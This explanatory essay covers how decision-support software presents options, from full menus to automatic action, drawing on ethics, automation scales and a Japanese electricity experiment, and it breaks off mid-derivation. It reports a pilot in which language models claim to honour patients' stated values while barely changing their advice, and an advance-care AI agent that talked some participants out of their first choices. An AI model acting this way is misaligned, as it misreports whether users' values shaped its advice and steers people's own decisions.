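# Options or a Single Recommendation: User Choice and Model Advice in Decision Support

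## What forms can computer advice take, from a full list of options to one answer?

A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision by giving them information, options or advice. Hospitals use these systems to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will miss a trial date, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places whose courts do so. Online shops use them to suggest products, and consumers increasingly get advice from AI assistants about which laptop or insurance plan to buy.

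Decision support systems differ widely in how much of the decision they leave to the person. Some list every option with some facts about each, some name a single best option, and some act by themselves unless somebody stops them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term "choice architecture" in 2008 for the way options are presented, including their number, order, wording and default. Every display of options has some choice architecture because it has to show them in some order.

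### Predictions and decisions

A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is. A decision is the choice of one option, and it also requires a view of how good or bad each outcome would be.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 12%. Whether the software should alert the nurse depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Let R be the risk, M the harm from a missed case and F the harm from a false alarm, and assume that an alert always leads to treatment in time. The expected harm is R × M without an alert and (1 − R) × F with one, so alerting is better whenever R is greater than F / (F + M). A hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should alert at any risk above 10%, which includes this patient. A hospital that considers it four times as bad should alert only above 20%, so the same prediction would not trigger an alert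 there.

Liu and colleagues point out that in practice a limited budget can also determine the threshold. They cite an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more cases but interrupt staff more often. A more accurate model would make the threshold easier to choose, but someone would still have to weigh missed cases against interruptions.

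To choose between options, a person also needs to know what would happen under each one, and a single risk score does not contain that. Judges in the United States can release a defendant before trial with or without conditions, set bail, or order detention. Some courts use the same risk score to decide who gets supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring or help from a counsellor. Imagine one defendant whose chance of missing court is 40% without supervision and 38% with it, and another whose chance falls from 25% to 10%. A court that supervises the riskiest person would pick the first defendant, even though supervision would lower the second defendant's risk by 15 percentage points and the first's by only 2.

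X stands for the recorded facts about a person, Y(0) for the outcome without the intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Choosing by risk means using E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if nobody intervenes. Choosing by effect means using the difference between E[Y(0) | X] and E[Y(1) | X]. Liu and colleagues find that most systems in use predict the outcome from pooled past records, without modelling what judges or doctors did in each case. These systems therefore estimate neither risk nor effect, and their predictions can go wrong when those practices change. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to help the neediest first, even where others would benefit more, but they want it to make that choice openly.

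Estimates for each option are harder to get, because a record shows only what happened under the option someone chose. Analysts have to infer what would have happened under the others, and their inferences can be wrong if the original decision depended on something nobody recorded, such as a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanour.

### Three treatments

Suppose a patient can have one of three treatments. Treatment A gives a 70% chance of recovery but causes fatigue. Treatment B gives a 66% chance without fatigue. Treatment C gives a 40% chance, with no known advantage to make up for it. Assume these figures are correct.

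Let recovery be worth 1 and no recovery 0, and let f be how bad the fatigue is for this patient on the same scale. Then A is worth 0.70 − f, B is worth 0.66 and C is worth 0.40. A is best if f is below 0.04, and B is best if f is above 0.04. B is therefore better for a patient who would give up more than four percentage points of recovery chance to avoid the fatigue. A lorry driver might well do so, while someone who can rest at home for a month might not.

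More medical data would not settle this, because f is a fact about the patient's life and wishes. It is private information, meaning facts or preferences that the person knows but the model does not have. A model could estimate f from the choices of similar patients, but it would then be predicting the patient's values as well as the patient's recovery.

C is a different matter. It is worse than B whatever f is, so a system can advise against C while knowing nothing about how this patient feels about fatigue. (The patient might still have a reason that the figures leave out, such as a bad reaction to B in the past.)

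### Six forms of advice

The table shows what each form of advice would display for these treatments, starting with the one that leaves the most to the patient.

| Form of advice | What the display shows | What the patient still does |
|---|---|---|
| All options with information | A: 70% recovery, fatigue. B: 66% recovery, no fatigue. C: 40% recovery. | Compares all three and chooses |
| Ranked list | 1. A (70%). 2. B (66%). 3. C (40%). | Accepts the order or looks past it |
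| Shortlist | A: 70% recovery, fatigue. B: 66% recovery, no fatigue. | Chooses between A and B |
| One recommendation | Recommended: A. | Accepts A or asks what else there is |
| Default | Treatment A starts on Monday unless you change it. | Nothing, or objects in time |
| Automatic action | Order sent: treatment A. Or no message at all. | Nothing, or tries to undo it |

The full list, the ranked list and the shortlist are all menus of two or more options from which the person must or may choose, but some are less neutral than others. For example, sorting by chance of recovery puts A on top, which is the right order only for patients whose f is below 0.04. The ranking therefore contains a judgement about fatigue, even though it looks like a plain report of the figures.

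The effect of a shortlist depends on what it leaves out. This patient loses nothing if C is removed but may lose the best treatment if B is. Designers can set the cut-off by hand or use a statistical method, such as a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

To recommend one treatment, the system needs some value for f. It can ask the patient, use an average from earlier patients, or leave fatigue out. The last option is the easiest to build, but a patient who sees only "Recommended: A" cannot tell that the system left fatigue out.

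If the patient does nothing, a default gives them treatment A, whereas a recommendation leaves them untreated for now. With automatic action, the system does not wait for an answer. This is common where little is at stake. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, mention music services that play the next song without asking and houses that set their own temperature. They would call such a system an agent that works on a person's behalf, and use "recommender" only for software that leaves the person some part in the choice.

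### Scales of automation

Engineers described most of these steps long before modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator and a computer could share control of a remote underwater vehicle, and proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the aim was to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but the original report had not set out to give any.

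People usually quote the wording from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. There is no separate level for a ranked list. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, which works much like a default. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always tells the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

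*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software for exploring data through interactive graphics, using systems from 36 papers, and found only five of the levels. In 20 of the papers, the software offered a few options rather than the whole set. Systems that act by themselves were less common. One system suggested several alternative designs in one part of the program and a single next step in another, so the levels describe individual functions better than whole programs.

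Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on interface design, objects to using a single scale from human control to computer control, because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. In the example of the three treatments, a program could do nearly all the work and still leave the patient in control of the result. It might calculate the recovery figures, let the patient move a slider for how much fatigue matters, and re-sort the list at once.

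Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had themselves refined the scale by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For instance, a hospital could have a model do all of the analysis but leave the choice to the doctor and patient.

Medicine now has newer scales, because clinical software has begun to prepare orders and contact patients as well as give advice. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published a five-level version in November 2026:

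- A0, informational support: the software shows the recovery figures for A, B and C.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends A.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares the order for A, and a clinician must approve that order for that patient before it goes out.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it sends the order itself, within set limits, and nobody approves the individual case.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it runs the treatment and adjusts it as the patient's condition changes.

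The levels are Liu and Liu's, and the treatments only illustrate them. Liu and Liu emphasize two boundaries most. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to produce output that can be acted on with a click. The second is between A2 and A3, where the clinician no longer approves each case. They classify a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The scale is a proposal, and they say independent researchers still have to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

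The lower end of the scale is coarse for a patient choosing between two options. Ranked lists, shortlists and single recommendations all seem to fall under A1, although they leave the patient in quite different positions. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, an institute that evaluates health technology, uses a four-level scheme and places most commercially available tools at the two lowest levels, assistive and semi-autonomous. PHTI holds that the full value of clinical AI requires moving up to supervised and full autonomy. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

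*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Each level is based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

All of these scales describe formal authority, which can differ greatly from actual influence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, from September 2026, distinguishes software that leaves the surgeon's options and independent assessment largely unchanged from software that shapes which options the surgeon considers and how they rank. Advice can amount to a decision if surgeons routinely defer to it or if the hospital makes it difficult to deviate. One cause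 of such deference is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong. A shortlist that omits B may therefore influence the outcome more than an open recommendation of A that the surgeon feels free to question.

### Expert users and personal choosers

An expert user decides about someone or something else, as a doctor or a judge does. Liu and colleagues write only about such users. In their setting, a few officials decide about many people, who can respond or appeal but not decide. The expert's answer can often be checked against a fact, such as a biopsy result after a radiologist assesses a tumour, or whether a released defendant comes to court.

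A personal chooser decides for themselves and bears the result. For such choosers, Jameson and colleagues propose measuring success differently, by whether people end up satisfied with what they chose. By this measure, it still counts as a success if someone rejects the system's suggestion and is happy with the alternative. The researchers admit this is an idealisation, since a shop may prefer to sell its own products and a health service may want people to eat better.

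Their running example is a tourist who wants a French-English dictionary for a smartphone. Software can cut a long list to a few candidates, or it can recommend one dictionary and explain why, so that the tourist can follow the reasoning, use part of it or reject it. It can also suggest what to look for, such as at least 30,000 entries. Such suggestions matter because people often start choosing without settled criteria and work them out as they go. The patient choosing among three treatments may likewise have no value for f until the display lists fatigue.

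The distinction between the two kinds of user is not always clear. A judge who weighs a defendant's liberty against public safety is making a value judgement, and no later event will show that the weighting was correct. A patient who picks C after misreading 40% as 90% has made an ordinary mistake. Many medical decisions involve both kinds of user, a doctor who can be right or wrong about the diagnosis and a patient who has to live with the treatment.

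The difference affects how researchers can judge an override, a decision to go against the system's recommendation. If a doctor overrides a diagnosis, later tests can often show whether the doctor or the model was right. But if the patient turns down A and takes B, the recovery figures alone cannot show that this was an error, even if the patient does not recover.

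## Does offering options respect a person's judgement?

A patient who chooses treatment B over treatment A gives a clue to how much fatigue matters to them, which the software may not know. This practical reason for offering options would no longer apply if software could predict the patient's choice, but many people would still want a say. The American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why in his 1986 Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice*.

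### Scanlon's three values of choice

Scanlon begins with the example of ordering from a restaurant menu. He wants a dish he will enjoy, and his own choice is usually good evidence of which dish that is. He calls this the predictive, or instrumental, value of choice. This value depends on the conditions, because a diner who is drunk or eager to show off some French may order badly. It also depends on who else could choose, because in an exotic restaurant Scanlon may get a better meal if a friend who knows the food orders for him.

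Other choices matter because the result expresses the person who made them. Scanlon calls this demonstrative value. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she likes if she chose it herself. The present means more if it reflects his feelings, his memory of her tastes and the trouble he took. He feels the same about the furniture in his flat, and more strongly about his career. Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger applied for the same job, he might prefer somebody else to decide, so that the outcome would not reflect how he had weighed merit against loyalty.

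Choice has symbolic value where people normally decide something for themselves unless they are incompetent. Taking the choice away from someone then marks them as incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if someone else would order him a better one, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food.

A single choice can have all of these values. A lorry driver who picks treatment B knows how fatigue would affect their job, may want the treatment to reflect what the job means to them, and would resent a doctor who assumed that drivers can't weigh such things.

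### What a perfect predictor would replace

If software could always predict which option a person would choose, it would reproduce their mistakes, so a patient who misread 40% as 90% would still get option C. Software that could always predict which option would suit the person best would avoid those mistakes, and the person's own choice could be no better than its prediction. Scanlon measures the predictive value of asking against the other available ways of selecting the outcome, so either program would remove that value.

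Choosing for oneself would mostly keep its demonstrative value. Software could order the same present that Scanlon would have picked, but he would not have spent an afternoon thinking about what his wife likes. The loss would be small for many other choices, such as one between two nearly identical antibiotics, which few people would use to express anything about themselves.

The symbolic value of a choice depends on what other people are allowed to decide. Suppose a hospital let most patients choose their treatment but had software choose for everyone over 80. The older patients would have reason to take offence, however accurate the software was. If the software chose every patient's antibiotics, it would single nobody out. People can also value the right to choose even if they never use it, so a service they can decline keeps more symbolic value than one they must accept.

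Scanlon uses the same values to explain when people are likely to accept a law that restricts choice for their own good. The wrong choice must cause a very serious loss, and the circumstances must make people's own choices unreliable protection against it. People must also lose little demonstrative value, and the mistake must be common enough that the law does not mark any group as inferior. Removing C from the three treatments comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, at least for patients who can tolerate B, but removing B does not, because a patient who prefers B to A may not be making a mistake.

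### The patient preference predictor

When patients cannot choose, for instance because they are unconscious, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, to decide as the patient would have. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that surrogates' accuracy in predicting patients' wishes rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. Many surrogates also find the task distressing. In 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reported that a simple indicator based on data about the general population predicted patients' wishes as accurately as surrogates did.

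In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) describe how to build a full version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondents themselves, such as their age, education, religion, health and experience of illness. Others would cover general goals, such as whether to prolong life even at a lower quality, and imaginary treatments.

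Rid and Wendler wanted each question to describe how burdensome a treatment is, what state the patient would probably be in afterwards, how likely that state is and how long it would last. They did not want to ask simply whether people would accept a particular treatment, such as gallbladder surgery, because a treatment is a means to an end. A statistical model would then link the answers to the respondents' characteristics. Their example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury. She has less than a 1% chance of recovering enough to reason, remember and communicate. The model would estimate her wishes from those of similar people who had considered similar circumstances.

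The predictor is meant only for cases in which nobody knows what the patient wanted and doctors cannot say which treatment is medically better. Doctors and relatives would receive the prediction as one piece of information. A hospital could go further and make the predicted treatment the default unless the family objected, or follow the prediction even if they did. In one large survey, 54% of respondents wanted their family to receive the prediction, if it made surrogates more accurate about what patients want. Another 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, 7% wanted doctors to follow it regardless, and 15% did not want it used at all.

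*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first test of a machine-learning preference predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with the best reaching 70.6%.

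Always guessing the more popular answer to a yes-or-no question can also score well above 50%, so the comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6% alone. The test covered one treatment, and participants answered a hypothetical question. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) found that no clinic had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal.

### Statistical guesses and the patient's own reasons

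Some philosophers object to the predictor even if it is accurate. Nathaniel Sharadin compares it to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus kills a man in a town where one company owns 99% of the blue buses. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, although 99% is far above the usual standard of proof in a civil case. The figure shows nothing about how the company trains its drivers or maintains its brakes. Similarly, the wishes of most people of a patient's age and education show nothing about the patient's own thinking.

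Stephen John gives the example of Jane, an elderly and observant Catholic. Her age and religion may both help predict which treatment she would want, but she regards only her religion as a reason for choosing a treatment. Using her age to predict her choice would therefore mean treating her according to something she thinks should not count.

Defenders of the predictor answer that it uses age as evidence of what Jane wants, not as a reason for her to want it. They imagine a patient called Tilquin, unconscious after a car accident, who was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it in decisions about her. Leaving it out of the prediction would respect that wish, but would raise the chance of giving her the wrong treatment from 25% to 45%. The defenders think the treatment usually matters more than the surrogate's reasoning, because the treatment is what happens to the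 patient. They accept that some patients would care more about how the decision is made, and that a patient's own objection to the predictor counts against using it.

This answer addresses predictive value well but demonstrative value less well, because a correct guess gives Jane the treatment she wanted without the result coming from her own judgement. A relative's guess has the same shortcoming. The objection therefore favours relatives over software only when the relatives know Jane's reasons and use them, and their record of accuracy suggests that this is far from guaranteed.

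In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the objection by using evidence from the patient's own life. They proposed further training a large language model, an AI that generates text, on a patient's emails, health records, social media posts or answers to questions about treatment. Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it, while the personalised model might predict from her writing that she would accept it. The personalised model would also estimate how strongly she felt and how much she would want her family to be involved.

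Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued against this idea in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), partly because such a model would not understand the patient's reasoning. Both later helped to build the Swiss predictor. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that the model could point to relevant evidence, such as an old email in which a patient said that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to live on like that.

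In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues for a search tool that shows the family the patient's own words, with their date and source, instead of a model trained on the patient's records. If the records contain a clear statement of the patient's wishes, such as an email, the model only obscures it, because training strips away the date, the recipient and whether the patient was joking. If they contain no such statement, the model will still produce an answer in the patient's style, probably drawn from the general population. The family may be unable to tell whether an answer reflects the patient's stated wishes or the general population.

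Marchegiani's dilemma sets a strict standard for useful evidence, counting only data that directly reflect the patient's beliefs or commitments. A hundred small medical decisions might reveal a consistent attitude to pain or risk even if none of them mentions tube feeding. Experiments on whether a language model can extract that attitude have produced modest results so far. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older model, a sample of 28 choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, and the sample choices resembled the test questions much more closely than old emails resemble a decision about life support.

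The case for prediction is strongest for incapacitated patients because they cannot make the choice. It does not apply to a patient who is awake, since a doctor can ask that patient directly and correct a misunderstanding immediately.

### The values inside a ranking

Software can also pre-empt a conscious patient's judgement by the way it ranks options. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued this in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, a system that IBM marketed to cancer doctors and that was trained by oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson took the details of a case from the patient's medical record, searched medical journals and textbooks, and displayed a ranked list of treatments in green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended).

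Watson ranked the options using figures for disease-free survival, the time that patients live without the cancer returning. McDougall describes the underlying value as maximising lifespan, which is close to that measure but not identical. Neither reflects how much a patient minds vomiting or months in hospital. Some people with a terminal illness choose more chemotherapy and others choose comfort, but Watson applied the same standard to all of them.

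McDougall argues that the patient's own values should drive the ranking of treatments from the start. Doctors could look up each treatment's side effects and discuss the ranked list with the patient, but she considers this too late, because the patient is then reacting to an order based on someone else's values. A single recommendation would worry her more than a list. She also fears that doctors and patients will mistake the computer's value judgement for the medically correct answer.

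McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" software, which would collect information about what the patient wants from treatment and rank the options accordingly. For the three treatments, it would record the patient's views on fatigue before ranking A or B first. She leaves open how such a system should respond when a patient's priorities change during an illness, or when doctor and patient disagree.

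In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisit the exchange between McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused evidence-based advice with decision-making and had overlooked how machine learning could use large datasets to personalise medicine. He is right that a patient can read Watson's list and still choose a lower-ranked amber option, but this matters less where doctors and patients routinely defer to the ranking. Data about other patients can also mislead when a patient's wishes are unusual.

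AI assistants that work in ordinary language look more flexible than Watson, because a patient can tell them what matters. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026), a physician, tested four language models on two medical cases. Basu added statements of the patient's values, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and had each model rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. When Basu had specified in advance which way a rating should move, Gemini 3 Pro's rating moved that way 62.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's always did.

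The models also differed before they knew anything about the patient's wishes. GPT-5.2 gave its recommendations an average rating of 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A clinic that chooses one of these models may therefore also be choosing a default attitude to treatment. Requiring GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not make it more responsive. Requiring it to score each treatment on several criteria raised the average shift from about 0.7 to 0.9 points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

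Basu's experiment was a pilot with one run per condition. It used models that newer ones have since replaced, and the models rated themselves. A small shift is not always a fault, since the same treatment can be best for patients with quite different values. Still, the results show that an assistant's claim to have considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected its advice.

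### When more options make people worse off

In his 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned a common assumption among economists that an extra option cannot hurt. The reason for the assumption, according to *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of Pomona College course notes, is that anyone who does not want the option can leave it alone. The same assumption lies behind showing people everything, which is the obvious remedy if rankings and recommendations contain hidden values.

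Dworkin replies that the person still has to deal with the option. They may spend time and money learning about it, and worry about making the wrong decision. They also become responsible for something that used to be a matter of luck. One of his examples is prenatal testing. Once parents can learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy, having the child becomes a choice. Other people can then ask the parents to justify it, or press them to choose differently. Even parents who would never have considered an abortion cannot return to the position they were in before the test existed.

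Illness can make choosing more of a burden. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a survey of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, 69% of whom agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their medical care to their doctor. It also cites evidence that patients generally want a lot of information about their illness but differ much more in how much they want to take part in decisions. A patient may therefore want to understand the options and still ask the doctor to choose. But patients who trust a doctor to choose may not trust software to do so, and someone who agrees with a general statement about leaving decisions to a doctor may still want to make a particular decision themselves.

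Shortening a list of options makes it less of a burden, but it also gives power to whoever writes the list. If a hospital leaves out option B and lists only A and C, nearly every patient will choose A, and the hospital will record that they chose it freely. A patient who would have preferred B may never learn that it existed. The choice then serves mainly to transfer responsibility from the hospital to the patient. Scanlon's later essay *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* opens with a case of this kind, in which someone racing to meet a deadline has to install a software update and clicks "Agree" without reading the terms. The conditions under which they choose give the choice little value to them.

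An AI assistant can influence the answer during a conversation as well. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes an AI agent that helps people plan their future medical care and reached 86.7% agreement with its users. One of its developers, Assistant Professor Choo, cautioned that high agreement could equally mean that the system had captured people's values or that they had gone along with it. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning. These participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, but their final answers are weaker evidence of what they would have wanted without the agent.

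### Libertarian paternalism and Sugden's reply

Thaler and Sunstein argue that because people make mistakes when they choose, designers should use their influence to help. In their best-known example, the director of a cafeteria notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. Something has to come first, so the director may as well put the fruit before the cake if that leaves customers better off. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it tries to improve people's choices, and libertarian because anyone who wants cake can still easily get it.

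They want customers to be better off by the customers' own standards, not the director's. They judge this by what a person would choose with complete information, unlimited mental ability and full self-control. This test is easy to apply to some mistakes. A patient who picks C after misreading 40% as 90% would change their mind on seeing the right figure, so a clearer display would help them by their own standards.

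Robert Sugden, a British economist, denies that the test always has an answer. A patient might take A when the display starts with recovery and B when it starts with fatigue, and Thaler and Sunstein would need to know which the patient really prefers. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that behavioural economists assume each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in one. The patient could understand every figure, reason without error and still feel differently about fatigue depending on what they read first. A designer who claims to have found the patient's true preference might be substituting their own.

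Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, even if those wants are inconsistent or change from day to day. On this view, the patient gains from being able to choose either A or B, and nobody needs to establish which is best for them.

His argument is persuasive for A and B, where the patient may have no settled view about fatigue. It is weaker for C, where the error is plain. It also does not settle where the cafeteria director should put the cake, since opportunity is almost the same in either order. One practical response is the slider for fatigue, which lets people re-sort the list themselves, so the designer would no longer have to guess at a preference that may not exist. The starting order would still have some influence, and experiments would have to measure how much.

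### Conditions for a respectful menu

Offering options respects a person's judgement only if the options differ in a way the person can judge. A patient can judge whether a slightly better chance of recovery is worth weeks of fatigue, but asking them to choose between two nearly identical antibiotics mostly adds work. The condition is harder to check for expert users such as radiologists, because respect for their judgement has to be weighed against the patient's interest in a correct diagnosis. Restricting an expert's choice can make the answer more accurate.

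The display also has to show what the choice is about. If a list puts A on top because it sorts by chance of recovery and ignores fatigue, the designer should state that on the display. A designer who offers a shortlist should state which options they removed and why, and let the person see those options. This matters most when the designer gains from a particular choice, for instance because the hospital earns more from treatment A.

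People need enough time and understanding to weigh the options, which the office worker clicking "Agree" did not have. Their answer must also be able to change the result. If an assistant asks how a patient feels about fatigue but recommends option A regardless of the reply, asking only appears respectful. A designer can test for this by entering opposite answers for the same case and checking whether the recommendation changes where it should.

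People should be able to hand the decision over. *Choosing how to decide* argues that patients in end-of-life care should choose how much a clinician helps them work out what they value. More help may lead to a treatment that fits their values better, but it also gives the clinician more influence over them. The article points out that doctors already let capable patients decide between two treatments by tossing a coin. By the same reasoning, a patient who has seen both options could ask the doctor or the software to pick, as long as they can take the decision back before treatment starts.

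## When does a person's own choice carry information the model lacks?

A hospital that knows the recovery figures for three treatments can give every patient the one that is best on average, or let patients choose. Patients who choose can use what they know about themselves, but some will pick the wrong treatment. Letting people choose gives better results when the gain from their private information is larger than the harm from their mistakes.

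### The condition as a formula

Let v(i, a) be how good option a is for person i. Let a* be the option with the highest average value, b(i) the option that is really best for person i, and c(i) the option that person i picks. E means the average over everyone. Choice beats giving everyone a* when

E[v(i, b(i))] − E[v(i, a*)] > E[v(i, b(i))] − E[v(i, c(i))]

The left side is the gain from private information, or how much better people would do if each got their own best option instead of a*. The right side is the loss from mistakes, or how far people's picks fall short of their best options. The term E[v(i, b(i))] appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition only requires that people do better on average with what they pick than with a*. Keeping the two sides separate still helps, because different changes affect them. Better data about patients shrinks the left side, since the model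 can then match treatments to people itself, while a clearer display shrinks the right side.

For the three treatments, suppose 25% of patients consider fatigue as bad as a 10-percentage-point drop in their chance of recovery, and the rest don't mind it at all. The model cannot tell which patients mind fatigue.

| Treatment | Patients who mind fatigue (25%) | Other patients (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
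| A for everyone | 60 | 70 | 67.5 |
| B for everyone | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| C for everyone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Each patient's best | 66 (B) | 70 (A) | 69 |

Private information is therefore worth up to 1.5 points, the difference between 69 and 67.5. A patient who minds fatigue loses 6 points by taking A, and one who does not loses 4 points by taking B. If each patient picks the wrong option with probability e, the average loss is (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4) × e, or 4.5e. Letting patients choose is better than giving them all A if 4.5e is less than 1.5, so e must be below one third. Patients who tossed a coin would average 66.75, less than the 67.5 they would average if the hospital gave them all A.

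Picking C is a much worse mistake. A patient who picks it loses 26 points if they mind fatigue and 30 if they do not, or 29 on average. If a share c of patients pick C, the average becomes 69 − 4.5e − 29c. Even if nobody confuses A with B, choice loses its advantage over giving everyone A once slightly more than 5% of patients pick C. If 10% confuse A with B and another 5% pick C, the average is 67.1, slightly lower than if everyone got A. If C is removed and 10% still confuse A with B, the average rises to 68.55, so in that case a shortlist of A and B is better than both the full list and a single treatment for all.

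The value of asking also depends on how evenly patients are divided. If 40% of them minded fatigue, A and B would tie on average at 66, and error-free choice would add 2.4 points. Patients could be wrong almost half the time and still do better on average than if they were all assigned A or all assigned B. If only 5% minded, choice could add at most 0.3 points, and an error rate above about 7% would cancel that gain. The limits are about the same if 90% mind, but the treatment to assign is then B.

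A hospital may be able to tell these groups apart. Suppose fatigue bothers 90% of lorry drivers, 40% of office workers and 5% of people who can rest at home. If patients in every group pick the wrong treatment 20% of the time, the hospital should give the drivers B, give the people at home A, and let the office workers choose.

### A household energy experiment in Japan

In 2013, the economist Charles Manski warned against assuming that either individuals or planners generally know better, because who knows better depends on the decision. *Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for using data to determine which people should choose for themselves and which should not; the final version appeared in *Econometrica* in January 2026.

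They tested the method with Japan's environment ministry in the summer of 2020, on 3,870 households around Osaka and Nagoya that had agreed to take part in an experiment. The programme paid households 100 yen, about one US dollar, for each kilowatt-hour they cut from their electricity use between 1 pm and 5 pm in the last week of August, compared with their average use in those hours in July. The researchers kept this baseline rule secret until August so that nobody could inflate their baseline by running the air conditioning all July.

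The researchers randomly assigned 1,486 households to be in the programme, 1,577 to stay out, and 807 to choose for themselves. The households that could choose had to send an email or a prepaid postcard to join, and 37% did. Nobody could lose money by joining, so the researchers suspect that inertia kept some of the others from joining.

Enrolling every household was not necessarily worthwhile, because running the programme cost about 291 yen per household. The benefit came from using less electricity when it was expensive to produce. Households paid a flat 25 yen per kilowatt-hour, while the researchers estimated that producing it at peak times cost 125 yen. For each kilowatt-hour saved, they counted half of that 100-yen gap as a benefit, the usual approximation when demand falls steadily as the price rises. They then added the value of needing fewer power plants in future and subtracted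 the running cost. They did not count the rebate, so a household that joined and saved very little could collect a small rebate while making society as a whole worse off.

### Takers and non-takers

Ida and colleagues call households that would join the programme if asked "takers" and the others "non-takers". In a group of households that look the same in the data, p is the share of takers, T is the average effect on social welfare of putting a taker in the programme, and N is the average effect of putting a non-taker in it.

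Let p be the share of the group who would opt in, T the average effect of being in on these takers, and N the average effect on the non-takers. Compared with keeping everyone out, letting people choose changes welfare by p × T, because only the takers are affected. Compared with putting everyone in, it changes welfare by −(1 − p) × N, because only the non-takers are affected. Free choice is therefore best when T is positive and N is negative. Otherwise, the planner should put the whole group in if the average effect, p × T + (1 − p) × N, is positive, and keep it out if not.

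The difficulty is that nobody can see which of the households assigned to the programme would have joined by themselves. Random assignment solves this, because each of the three groups should contain about the same share of takers. The households that could choose differ from those kept out only in that their takers joined. Dividing the difference in average welfare between these two groups by the share that joined gives T:

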